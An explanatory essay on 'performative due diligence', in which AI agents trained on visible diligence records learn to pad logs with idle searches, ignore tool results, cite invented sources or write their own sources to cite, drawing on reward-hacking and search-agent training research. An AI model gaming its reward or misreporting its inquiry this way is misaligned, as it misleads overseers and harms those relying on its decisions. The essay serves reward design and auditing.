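# Performative due diligence in AI agents trained on visible diligence records

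## What due diligence is for and how its record comes to be rewarded

Due diligence is inquiry made before a decision to find facts that would change it. A company that plans to buy another reads its contracts and accounts before paying, and a lender looks into a borrower's debts. The inquiry is useful only because the buyer can still back out and the lender can still refuse. Due diligence leaves a visible record, called the diligence record, of logged searches, cited sources, listed risks and completed checklist items.

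Developers can train an AI agent to do this work. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reading the results, until it gives an answer or makes a decision. If the training rewards the diligence record, the agent may learn to produce the record and little else. *Performative due diligence* is a diligence record produced by an agent that either made no inquiry that could have changed its decision or would have ignored the findings. Researchers have run few direct experiments on agents that make consequential decisions. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, citation, rubric-based training and tasks in a computer terminal, so applying it to contracts or loans requires extrapolation.

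### A supplier to sign or decline

Suppose an agent must decide whether its firm should sign with a supplier. The supplier is sound with probability 0.8 and defective with probability 0.2. Signing with a sound supplier yields 100, signing with a defective one loses 300, and declining yields 0. An agent that signs without checking can expect

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 80 − 60 = 20.

An agent that learns whether the supplier is sound before deciding will sign only if it is, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The difference of 60 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning an answer instead of before.

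A fact is *decision-relevant* if at least one possible answer would make a different decision better. The condition of the supplier's products is decision-relevant because declining the contract is better than signing it if they are defective. The year the supplier opened its second office almost certainly isn't. Relevance depends on all the answers an inspection could have given, so one that finds nothing wrong was still worth making, since a bad finding would have stopped the contract. A clean result is no sign that the inspection was done only for show.

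### Why overseers look at the record

An overseer, meaning whoever supervises the agent or scores its training, wants to know whether the inquiry could have changed the decision. Finding out takes a lot of work. With a human analyst, the overseer would have to sit alongside and follow the reasoning. An AI agent's tool calls are easy to log, so the overseer can at least check which searches ran. But to learn whether the results made any difference, the overseer has to redo the work or rerun the agent with different findings.

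Outcomes are slow to show whether an agent inspects contracts before signing them. An agent that signs every contract unchecked collects 100 four times out of five, as often as one that inspects first. The two differ only in the remaining fifth of cases, and only once the defect has surfaced, which may be months after the signature. The gap of 60 would be plain over many contracts, but it would appear too late for a training run that needs a score within minutes, whereas the diligence record is available at once and anyone can read it.

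Organisations had this problem long before AI agents did. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, described people in organisations who "ask for reports and do not read them", and who sometimes act before the information they requested arrives. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog essay that summarises the paper, sets out several reasons. The people who gather information are often not the people who use it, and gatherers may care more about volume than relevance. Decision-makers also expect to be judged in hindsight, so they collect information on as many outcomes as they can, more than they could use. A subtler reason is that information serves as a symbol that a competent person made the decision properly, and more of it signals more competence, whether or not it is relevant. A later article in the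 MIT Sloan Management Review, *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, offers some supporting data. Conflict and uncertainty seemed to make people generate more analysis, which sometimes had limited effect on their decisions.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave a broader account, which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and written procedures) from its day-to-day work. Outsiders such as investors and courts grant an organisation legitimacy partly for its structure, so it adopts the elements they regard as rational and then loosens the link between those elements and the work. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Their nearest example to a diligence record is the econometric analysis that accompanies a company's plans. It helps to win over investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe"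 it, and if the plan fails, managers can produce it as evidence that they followed prudent procedure. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, and much less of it where customers can inspect the product. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees, they wrote, tend to accept the ceremony at face value. The article is theoretical and closes by proposing tests, among them whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections. It also argues that the staff who keep up the ceremony still get the real work done by coordinating informally, out of sight. That reassurance transfers poorly to AI agents, because an agent that skips an inspection usually has no colleague who quietly carries it out.

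### How a record earns reward

Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model (the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions) to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm receives only the reward, with no information about which actions earned it. If an attempt scored well because of one good search but also included nine pointless ones, the algorithm makes all ten somewhat more likely, unless enough other attempts show that the nine add nothing.

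A developer who wants good supplier decisions but can only score memos is using a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the quality wanted. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy while doing worse on the objective behind it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) takes this definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022) and applies it to invented references. A diligence record can become the proxy through human raters, rubrics, or bonuses for form.

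Developers show raters pairs of answers, record which one they prefer in each pair, and train a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward. A rater with ten minutes to compare two supplier memos can count the sources but can't visit the factory. Naboulsi argues that an invented citation looks just as well supported as a real one to anyone who doesn't check, and that most pipelines omit the check because it costs too much.

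The paper treats this as a hypothesis, and its evidence is indirect. Naboulsi trained a preference model on surface features of citations alone, with no information about whether the cited works existed. That model favoured the output of post-trained language models (those tuned further after their initial training on text) 86% of the time, and a comparison at equal citation counts showed that it was rewarding quantity. So a careless evaluator would reward more citations. Naboulsi never varied the reward during training, so what the human raters behind real models rewarded remains an open question.

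A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, and a *verifier*, often another language model, decides which of them an answer meets. Suppose a developer gives a supplier memo 3 points for a litigation search, 2 for at least three independent sources, 2 for at least five risks, and 3 for a recommendation that follows from the findings. A verifier that sees only the memo will award the first seven points for what is written there, whether or not the agent did the work. For the last three, it can check that the recommendation fits the reported findings, but not whether the agent would have recommended something else if the findings had been bad. Access to the tool log would expose searches that never ran, but it wouldn't show that either.

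Some training schemes pay for the form of the inquiry directly. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied deep research agents, which answer difficult questions over many rounds of searching. They write the common reward for such agents as

R = λ R_format + (1 − λ) R_answer,

where R_format scores whether the tags and tool calls are well formed, R_answer scores whether the final answer is correct, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the form counts. Neither term measures whether the agent used what the search returned.

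The supplier example shows roughly how large the problem is. Let λ be 0.2, let each term be 1 or 0, and let the correct answer be to sign with a sound supplier and decline a defective one. An agent that runs one tidy search, ignores the result and always signs averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. An agent that obtains a decisive report and acts on it gets 1. The careful agent's advantage is only 0.16, all of it from the correctness term. The careless agent earns 84% of the available reward but only a quarter of the available money (20 out of 80), because the formula treats a wrong signature like any other error, though it loses the firm 300. These numbers are invented, and a developer could narrow the gap between reward and money by weighting errors by their cost, provided somebody knows the costs at training time.

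Bonuses for citations have a similar limit. In the training scheme that Ma and colleagues propose, the agent must declare at each step whether the last results helped, and cite them if they did. It earns +1 for the step if the tags are well formed, the declaration matches the presence or absence of a citation, and every cited identifier belongs to a document that the tool returned. Otherwise it earns −1. The agent can't earn the +1 by citing an invented document, but it can still do so by citing a real document that played no part in its reasoning, so the scheme includes further terms that address how the agent uses documents.

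### Three ways for the record to fail

A *false record* reports a search that was never run or a source that does not exist. For example, the agent writes that it searched the court register although the tool log contains no such search, or it cites an inspection report that nobody wrote. An overseer can catch this by checking the log or trying to find the source, without judging whether the firm should sign. Trying to find the source can be laborious because, as Naboulsi points out, deciding whether a reference refers to anything means searching the whole published literature. A false entry can also accompany real work, as when an agent reads a genuine report but gets its title wrong.

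An *idle inquiry* leaves a true record of work that could not have changed the decision. For example, an agent looks up a supplier's founding date, office addresses and last four press releases, cites each accurately, and signs. Every entry would pass an audit. To find the fault, someone has to ask whether any result of each search would have made declining the better choice. That requires understanding the decision and its stakes, which a verifier with a checklist may not.

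With an *ignored result*, the agent does real work that could have settled the matter, but it would have signed whatever came back. If it fetches an inspection report that happens to be favourable, its record is indistinguishable from that of an agent that read the report carefully. Ma and colleagues call the form of this that arises in training *tool-call hacking*: the policy earns high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They consider retrieval tools especially prone to it. When an agent runs code or a calculation, it uses the output directly, and a failure tends to show up as a wrong value or an error message. A retrieved document affects the answer only through the agent's reasoning, and the agent can reach the same answer from memory or by guessing. As they describe the symptom, meaningful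 changes to the returned text produce no corresponding change in the reasoning or the answer. An overseer can look for it by *counterfactual replay*, rerunning the agent from a recorded point with one piece of evidence removed, altered or added.

The three failures have the same effect on the firm. If the agent signs by default, its decision is worth 20 on average, the same as if it had not checked, minus the cost of the searches. Its record may still match, line for line, that of an agent whose decisions are worth 80.

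None of these failures requires an intention to deceive. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so an agent can learn to search before it signs without understanding what the searches are for. Naboulsi explicitly makes no claim of deceptive alignment, in which a model feigns agreement with its training objective while pursuing another, or of strategic deception, because the study tests for neither. In the closest earlier result that Naboulsi cites, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback learn to mislead evaluators although nobody trains them to. Meyer and Rowan took a similar view of people, writing that the confidence and good faith that ceremony generates are "in no way fraudulent". These studies can't rule out intent in a particular agent. But an overseer who looks only for lies will miss an agent that ran every search it listed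 and reported each result accurately, but was always going to sign.

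## Why rewarding the record pulls effort away from the inquiry

Developers limit how many steps an agent may take, or how much text it may produce, before it decides, so each search leaves less effort for the others. Suppose the agent in the supplier example has 10 units of effort. An empty search, whose result could not change the decision, uses 1 unit and adds one item to the diligence record. The real check, which settles whether the supplier is sound, uses 6 units and also adds one item.

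If the reward is one point per item, an agent that runs ten empty searches scores 10. An agent that makes the real check has 4 units left for empty searches, so it scores 1 + 4 = 5. Training will therefore favour the empty searches, even though an agent that works this way signs without checking and brings the firm 20 on average, compared with 80 for the agent that makes the real check.

The developer can push back by rewarding the decision as well. Let the reward be the number of items plus λ times the decision's payoff. (In the formula from Ma and colleagues, λ weighted the form of the inquiry. Here it weights the payoff.) The real check wins when

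5 + 80λ > 10 + 20λ,

so λ must exceed 5/60, or about 0.083. The 5 is the number of record points the agent gives up by checking, and the 60 is the value of information. The threshold looks small only because the payoffs run into the hundreds while each item earns a single point.

The threshold for λ rises with the number of units a check takes. A check that takes c units earns one item and displaces c empty ones, so λ must exceed (c − 1)/60, which is about 0.017 for a check that takes 2 units and 0.15 for one that takes 10. A check that takes more than 10 units exceeds the agent's budget, so no value of λ helps. A larger budget would make such checks possible but wouldn't lower the threshold. With 100 units, the blind agent collects 100 items and an agent that makes the six-unit check collects 95, so checking still loses 5 points. Lower stakes also raise the threshold. If a defective supplier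 cost the firm 30 instead of 300, checking would gain only 6 on average and λ would have to exceed 0.83.

Some training schemes reward the presence of record items as one term among several. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on small language models, scores the structure of a run with checks such as whether each calculator call has exactly one matching observation. It separately represents whether the run includes a verification step. Neither measure captures whether the verification could have changed the answer.

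### Late and noisy outcomes

The payoff term works only if the developer can see the payoff in time. Suppose the developer scores each decision after a fixed period, by which time a share d of the defects has surfaced, and counts every other signed contract as a gain of 100. The blind agent then appears to earn

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × [d × (−300) + (1 − d) × 100] = 100 − 80d.

The careful agent still earns 80, because it declines the defective suppliers. Its apparent advantage is 80d − 20.

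| Share of defects surfaced | Apparent advantage of checking | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 4 | 1.25 |
| 25% or less | zero or negative | no value works |

If fewer than a quarter of the defects have surfaced by the day of scoring, the payoff term itself rewards signing contracts without investigating them, because the contracts a careful agent turned down still look profitable. Raising λ then strengthens that incentive.

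Scoring errors have a milder effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports experiments in which the verifier passed 10% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and failed 20% of right ones. Such errors shrink the average reward difference between right and wrong answers to 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 of its original size. The same reduction would cut the supplier gap from 60 to 42 and raise the threshold for λ to about 0.12. A developer who knows the error rates can rescale the reward to compensate, and in those experiments training with corrected rewards stayed close to training with error-free ones.

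Chance also makes the advantage of careful inquiry hard to detect, even when every payoff is correct and on time. At λ = 0.1 the careful agent averages 13 points and the blind one 12, but the blind agent's reward is 20 with a sound supplier and −20 with a defective one. It would take roughly a thousand attempts of each kind for the one-point difference to reach two standard errors, whereas the difference in item counts is the same in every attempt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general trade-off between rewards for outcomes, which are sparse, and rewards for intermediate steps, which give denser feedback but are easier to hack if the developer specifies them badly.

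### Paying for one task out of two

Economists encountered this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and would drill the tested skills instead. In the single-task model that was usual at the time, pay only motivates effort and spreads risk, but when a job has several tasks, pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them.

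One of their models concerns a building contractor who can finish on time, which the homeowner can measure, and can take care over details, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless without that care. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. A contractor on a fixed sum is willing to put in some hours and doesn't mind how he divides them between the two, so he follows the homeowner's instructions. Any bonus for punctuality leads him to put all his attention into finishing on time.

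In a more general version of the model, the right level of pay for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of the measured task. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, C₁₂ is positive and the right pay falls, possibly to zero or below. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the right pay rises. Empty searches and the real check compete because they draw on the same 10 units.

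The fixed-wage result assumes a worker who will do some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it. It therefore applies to an AI agent only if earlier training left the language model with some tendency to check, in which case a reward per item could train that tendency away.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI agents and cover this case. They assume an agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the developer's real objective, which earlier training has instilled to some degree. They prove that if effort is finite and the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, the agent puts less effort into the uncovered ones than would be ideal. They argue that giving the agent more tools makes this worse, because each pair of tools adds more to check, such as whether the agent properly used one tool's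 output as the other's input. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and few developers will test them all.

The paper is theoretical and does not test its predictions. Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but that claim is broader than a developer of a supplier agent needs to worry about. The theorem guarantees that there will be some shortfall but does not give its size. A developer who finds a way to score the one check that matters has dealt with most of the problem, even if many lesser qualities go unscored. Wang and Huang also concede that the shortfall shrinks when effort on a scored quality improves an unscored one.

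### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy can mislead. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its average under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

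J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The item count fails this test. Let π make the real check and four empty searches, and let π′ make ten empty searches. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score from 5 to 10 but lowers the payoff from 80 to 20.

Raising λ to 0.1 makes the careful plan the highest scorer, but the reward is still hackable. An agent that only makes the real check earns 1 + 8 = 9 points, while one that runs ten empty searches and then signs blindly earns 12. A λ above 0.15 removes that reversal, but another appears if the agent can vary how often it checks, as a language model that picks its actions at random can. At λ = 0.2, an agent that checks half the time and fills its remaining effort with empty searches earns 17.5 points and brings in 50. An agent that checks 60% of the time and runs no empty searches brings in more, 56, but earns only 11.8 points.

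Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can make small adjustments to the probability of every action, only two kinds of proxy guarantee that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward: those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and those that score every policy the same. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so if two rewards have different weights, some small adjustment improves one and worsens the other. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that provides this guarantee.

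The definition is strict, as its authors say, and hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the policy the developer started from. The supplier reward passes this test at λ = 0.1, because its highest-scoring plan brings in 80. The test is more practical for a developer choosing λ, but it covers only the best-scoring policy, and training often stops short of that. The stricter definition doesn't depend on where training ends up.

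### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a reversal exists, but not how an agent reaches one. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart follows from random error. Suppose a developer trains on the supplier memos that cite the most sources. Some cite many because the agent looked hard, and others because the supplier is often in the news. If care and news coverage follow normal distributions with the same spread, a memo with ten more sources than average reflects only five sources' worth of extra care. Choosing such memos still helps, but less than the count suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this benefit depends on how the errors are distributed. If extreme errors are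 common enough compared with extreme merit, the correlation between score and merit turns negative among the top scores. An agent that gets stuck in a loop and issues a thousand queries is one such extreme error, and its record would rank highest.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range anyone has observed. Among memos that list three to eight risks, a longer list may well reflect closer reading. If training rewards each listed risk, the list could grow to sixty. By then the agent has run out of risks specific to the supplier and is adding generic ones such as earthquakes and currency swings, which make the pending lawsuit at number 41 easy to miss. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply once the system leaves the familiar range.

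Searches illustrate the *causal* mechanism. An analyst worried about a supplier runs more searches and also visits the factory. The worry causes both, so the searches are a good sign of a visit. Rewarding searches produces more searches but no more factory visits. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives unit tests as a parallel from programming. Careful developers write them, but a language model can write passing tests without the care that usually accompanies them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same point about answers that grow longer without getting better.

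In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone manipulates a measure because their goals differ from those of whoever set it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed the snakes. An agent that earns a point per source and can write to the firm's shared files could likewise create its own sources by saving a note about the supplier, retrieving it and citing it. It could learn to do this without any hostile purpose if a few high-scoring training runs happened to include this sequence.

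*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post, criticizes the classification's adversarial category as too broad to be of much use and questions whether Goodhart's law was ever about regressional error. The distinction between regressional and adversarial error still matters for a developer deciding what to fix. Better statistics on past memos would correct for news coverage, but they would not stop an agent from writing its own sources.

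### Why a correlation may not survive training

Rewarding the item count can eventually lower payoffs, even if a developer has data showing that longer records went with better decisions before training. Suppose that before training, half of the agent's runs include the real check and four empty searches, and the other half stop after two empty searches. Record length then correlates perfectly with payoff, because five-item records average 80 and two-item records average 20. Training on the item count first makes the five-item runs more common, so the average payoff rises. Eventually the agent tries runs of six or more empty searches, which score higher without the real check. As these runs replace the five-item runs, the average payoff falls to 20.

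Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. They warn that good behaviour early in training can lead developers to trust a proxy that later fails.

The original correlation described only the runs the agent was already making. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this limit into its definition of a proxy, which is a reward that correlates with the true one on the states and actions that a starting policy visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives how bad the result could be after training moves the policy away from there. In slightly simplified notation, the lowest possible average true reward is

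M + V × [r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)].

M is the average true reward under the starting policy, V is its standard deviation, and r is the correlation between the true reward and the proxy. P is the number of standard deviations by which training has raised the proxy. D, a chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations if D is 1, its smallest possible value for that gain. At D = 2 the guaranteed gain is 0.2, and at D = 5 the true reward could end up 0.4 standard deviations below where it started. These are worst cases, and a trained agent may do much better. But a high correlation guarantees improvement only near the starting policy, and training for high proxy scores moves the agent away from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)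 concludes that developers need to validate a proxy under the pressure it will face in use, though it notes that not every proxy turns harmful. For the supplier agent, that would mean repeatedly comparing item counts with payoffs during training.

### When a required record brings real inquiry with it

So far, padding the record has always taken the agent less effort than checking. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, study evaluations where this need not be true. A student can raise a test score by cheating and a homework score by looking up the answers, but studying raises both. They object to treating all effort to score well as gaming, and they prove that an evaluator can obtain the effort it wants if and only if the agent cannot score better by shifting that effort into something unwanted.

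The supplier agent can earn more items through empty searches than through the check, because six units of effort earn six items through searches and only one through the check. If the checklist instead asks for eight details that appear only in the inspection report, and a verifier compares them with the original, the check earns 8 points and the remaining empty searches earn 4. The total is 12, compared with 10 for empty searches alone, so the agent will check even when λ is zero. It may still ignore what it finds, since signing regardless of the report earns the same 12 points, but any positive λ then makes it favor acting on the report.

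Capping the record also helps. If the checklist has five lines and extra items earn nothing, the careful and the blind agent both score 5, so again any positive λ favours the check. Demanding more items can backfire, because a pass mark of six would exclude the careful agent, whose budget allows only five. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a related result for people whom an algorithm accepts or rejects. In its model, the relative cost and effectiveness of manipulation and real improvement determine the overall pattern of behaviour, and moving the pass mark changes only where each person switches between manipulation and improvement.

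A required search can also make the real check easier. An agent that must consult the court register may find a lawsuit that names the faulty part, and following that up might take 2 units of effort instead of 6. The threshold for λ would then drop from 0.083 to 0.017. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of complementary tasks, where doing one makes the other easier and rewarding the measured one is right.

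Software engineering offers some encouraging evidence. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with a rubric that scores the quality of its verification throughout a run, and the agent solved 69.7% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That figure reflects the whole recipe, including the base model and earlier fine-tuning, so it shows that such a reward is compatible with good results but not that the reward caused them. Programmers can also test code within minutes, and nobody can test a supplier that quickly.

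Sometimes the record is a fairer basis for reward than the outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add it to the cart. The user's goal is not met, but the agent did its part well, and rewarding only the outcome would discourage what it did. The paper's verifier therefore scores process and outcome separately.

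A record also makes later auditing possible, since an overseer would have little to investigate without one. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for following a reference line of reasoning, meant to make an agent's derivation auditable. Separate rewards for evidence and answers still provide the basis for correctness. Audits can also change the incentive if someone carries them out. If an overseer investigates one run in twenty and deducts more than 100 points whenever the real check is missing, the blind agent's expected score drops below the careful agent's 5.

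One inequality covers the cases for and against rewarding the record per item. Let the real check earn k items and cost as much effort as c empty ones, and let G be its apparent payoff advantage at the time of scoring. The agent does better by checking when

λ × G > c − k.

If faking the record takes more effort than doing the inquiry, so that k exceeds c, rewarding the record also produces the inquiry as long as G isn't negative. If faking takes less effort, whether the agent does the inquiry depends on λ and G, and a developer who can't observe outcomes in time can't use G.

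That last situation is common in agents' work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for judging final results correctly also got better at finding the first wrong step, so outcome rewards can produce some checking without rewarding a record. On agent tasks, the two models trained to reason at length improved by 5.4 and 4.5 points on average, and a third model by 2.5. The gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics, which the paper attributes to how agents fail. An error in a proof is in a particular line, but an agent may fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no wrong step to find.

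## What happens when agents are rewarded for searching

The usual reward for search agents combines a format score with a correctness score, so an agent that ignores its search results and answers correctly from memory still gets the full reward. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) used this reward, with a weight of 0.1 on format, in the first of two training stages for a small search model.

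Models can answer many standard test questions from memory. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters, without any search, correctly answered 55.7% of one set of trivia questions and an average of 29.1% across seven sets.

Developers can partly prevent agents from answering from memory by choosing different questions. Singh and colleagues built a training set in which every question depends on at least one recent fact. They kept a question only if two models with web access gave the same correct answer and a third model without web access failed. An agent can hardly do well on such questions without using what it finds. It is harder to rule out uninformed answers when the task is to sign or decline a supplier, because an agent that always signs is right about four suppliers out of five without knowing anything about them.

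### Evidence of tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues studied tool-call hacking only with retrieval tools, because an agent that ignores code output is easier to catch. They describe two symptoms: the agent settles into a narrow or repetitive pattern of calls, and it stops responding to meaningful changes in the returned text.

Their evidence for the first symptom comes from DeepResearcher, an existing agent whose training rewards only format and correct answers. They measured how evenly it spread its calls over the available tools, using the normalised entropy

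H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. It fell as DeepResearcher trained. When Ma and colleagues retrained the agent with an additional tool, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. If the remaining calls went to a third tool, H was about 0.22.

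Narrow tool choice is only indirect evidence that an agent ignores its results. Web search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a snippet may already contain the answer to a trivia question. An agent that read every snippet closely and needed nothing else would produce the same figures. The narrow choice probably wasn't ideal, since the retrained agent scored 2.4 to 3.2 points below the original on five of seven question sets. But that shows the agent used the extra tool poorly, not that it ignored results. Opening one page for every thirty searches would also be a serious fault in an agent that vets suppliers, because the defect is likely to be deep inside a report.

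Another of their experiments counts against the strongest version of the claim, that the agent's answers don't depend on its tools at all. They gave DeepResearcher a deliberately irrelevant tool and tested it on two sets of biomedical questions. Its scores fell from 38.9 to 31.8 and from 42.1 to 37.6. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's pattern of tool calls is brittle, but if its answers didn't depend on its tools, a useless tool should have lowered its scores very little.

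The most direct evidence is for the second symptom. Ma and colleagues replaced the search results with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it was looking for. They print one example and report that the pattern held across queries. They give no counts, so we can't tell from this work how common the behaviour is.

### Agents search too much even when nobody pays them to

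Tang and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for the answer alone. By step 50 of training, it had almost stopped answering questions without searching. The share of searches it ran after it already had enough evidence rose to about half. They call both habits *over-searching*. A search is unnecessary if the agent could have answered from memory, and redundant if it has already found enough evidence.

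Training that rewards correct answers favours extra searches, because they sometimes fix a wrong answer and are never penalised. Tang and colleagues trained three different models this way, and each ended up searching on every question it could have answered from memory.

An agent that searches more than it needs to can still read the results carefully. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 29.1% of questions correctly from memory and 50.2% after it had learned to search, so many of its searches must have helped. But useful and unnecessary searches look alike to an overseer reading the log.

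Developers have rewarded agents both for searching more and for searching less. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe ReZero, which rewards an agent for trying again after a failed search, and R1-Searcher++, which favours the correct answer that uses the fewest retrievals. They write that too many queries raise cost and delay, while too few risk missing critical evidence.

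### Paying for effort when the answer is right

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted their agent to search for longer. Search engines can miss a document because the query uses the wrong alias or keyword, so an agent that gives up early may miss evidence that a reworded query would find. They added a bonus for effort,

R_effort = min(0.005 N, 0.15) × R_acc, with R_acc = 0.9y.

N is the number of tool calls of any kind, including page reading and calculations. A language model grades the answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and y is that grade. A fully correct answer earns 0.9, plus 0.0045 for each call up to the thirtieth. The bonus for tool calls is therefore at most 0.135, and it may be smaller in practice because Nong and colleagues also cap the total reward at a value they don't state.

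Because the bonus is multiplied by R_acc, a wrong answer earns no bonus, even after thirty calls. Extra calls also can't raise a worse answer's reward above a better one's. An answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.675 × 1.15 = 0.776, while a fully correct answer without any calls earns 0.9.

The gate does not discourage idle searches when the model already knows the answer. Such a model earns 0.9 if it answers at once and up to 1.035 if it makes thirty idle calls first. A separate penalty deducts 0.05 for each repetition the system detects, up to a total of 0.5, so one detected repetition cancels the bonus from about eleven calls. This discourages an agent from repeating the same query, but the agent could still make thirty different idle searches.

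The training algorithm can amplify this small bonus. For each group of sixteen attempts at a question, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all sixteen attempts are fully correct, and half make 10 calls while half make 20. Their rewards are 0.945 and 0.990, which become −1 and +1 after rescaling, as far apart as if half the answers had been wrong. So when every attempt succeeds, the agent can end up learning mainly from the number of calls. Questions that every attempt gets right tend to be easy ones, where extra searches are least likely to help.

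The trained agent improved on the model it started from, rising from 51.1% to 59.8% on one benchmark and by 3.9 and 2.1 percentage points on two others. Nong and colleagues never trained a version without the bonus, so its share of the gain is unknown. They did remove other parts, including a window that deletes the text of all but the five latest tool results. The agent averaged 54.9 calls per question with the window and 29.5 without it, although the bonus was the same in both cases. The bonus stops at thirty calls, so something else must have sustained the longer searches.

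The window also helps show whether the agent noticed what it found. Once the system deletes a result, only what the agent wrote down in its reasoning remains. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which a deleted result contained valid evidence for the answer, and in 44 of them the agent had recorded that evidence. The other 11 runs all had more than 40 calls, and in runs that long the agent failed to record the evidence about a third of the time. In a very long record, a search that found the decisive fact doesn't guarantee that the agent noticed it.

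### Paying for searches that cover new ground

Singh and colleagues describe a cruder failure in an agent rewarded only for correctness. Its tool use rises while its training reward and its accuracy on held-out questions both fall, and it ends up repeating identical calls. They label this reward hacking, but an agent that exploits its reward should earn more of it, so unstable training seems at least as good an explanation.

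In their second training stage, a language model labels every call. A search is either new or redundant. Opening a page counts as exploration if the page is new, as verification if it checks a claim against another source, and as redundant if the agent has already used up its allowance of one such check per claim. With F for the format score, the reward is

- 0.1F + max(1 − ρ, 0.5) if the answer is correct,
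- 0.1F + 0.2 min(1, S/8) + 0.2 min(1, Q/16) if it is wrong.

Here ρ is the share of all calls that are redundant, S is the number of new searches minus the number of redundant ones, and Q is the same difference for page readings. A wrong answer can therefore earn up to 0.5, and a correct answer in the proper format earns at least 0.6. The credit for wrong answers lets the algorithm learn even when every attempt at a question fails.

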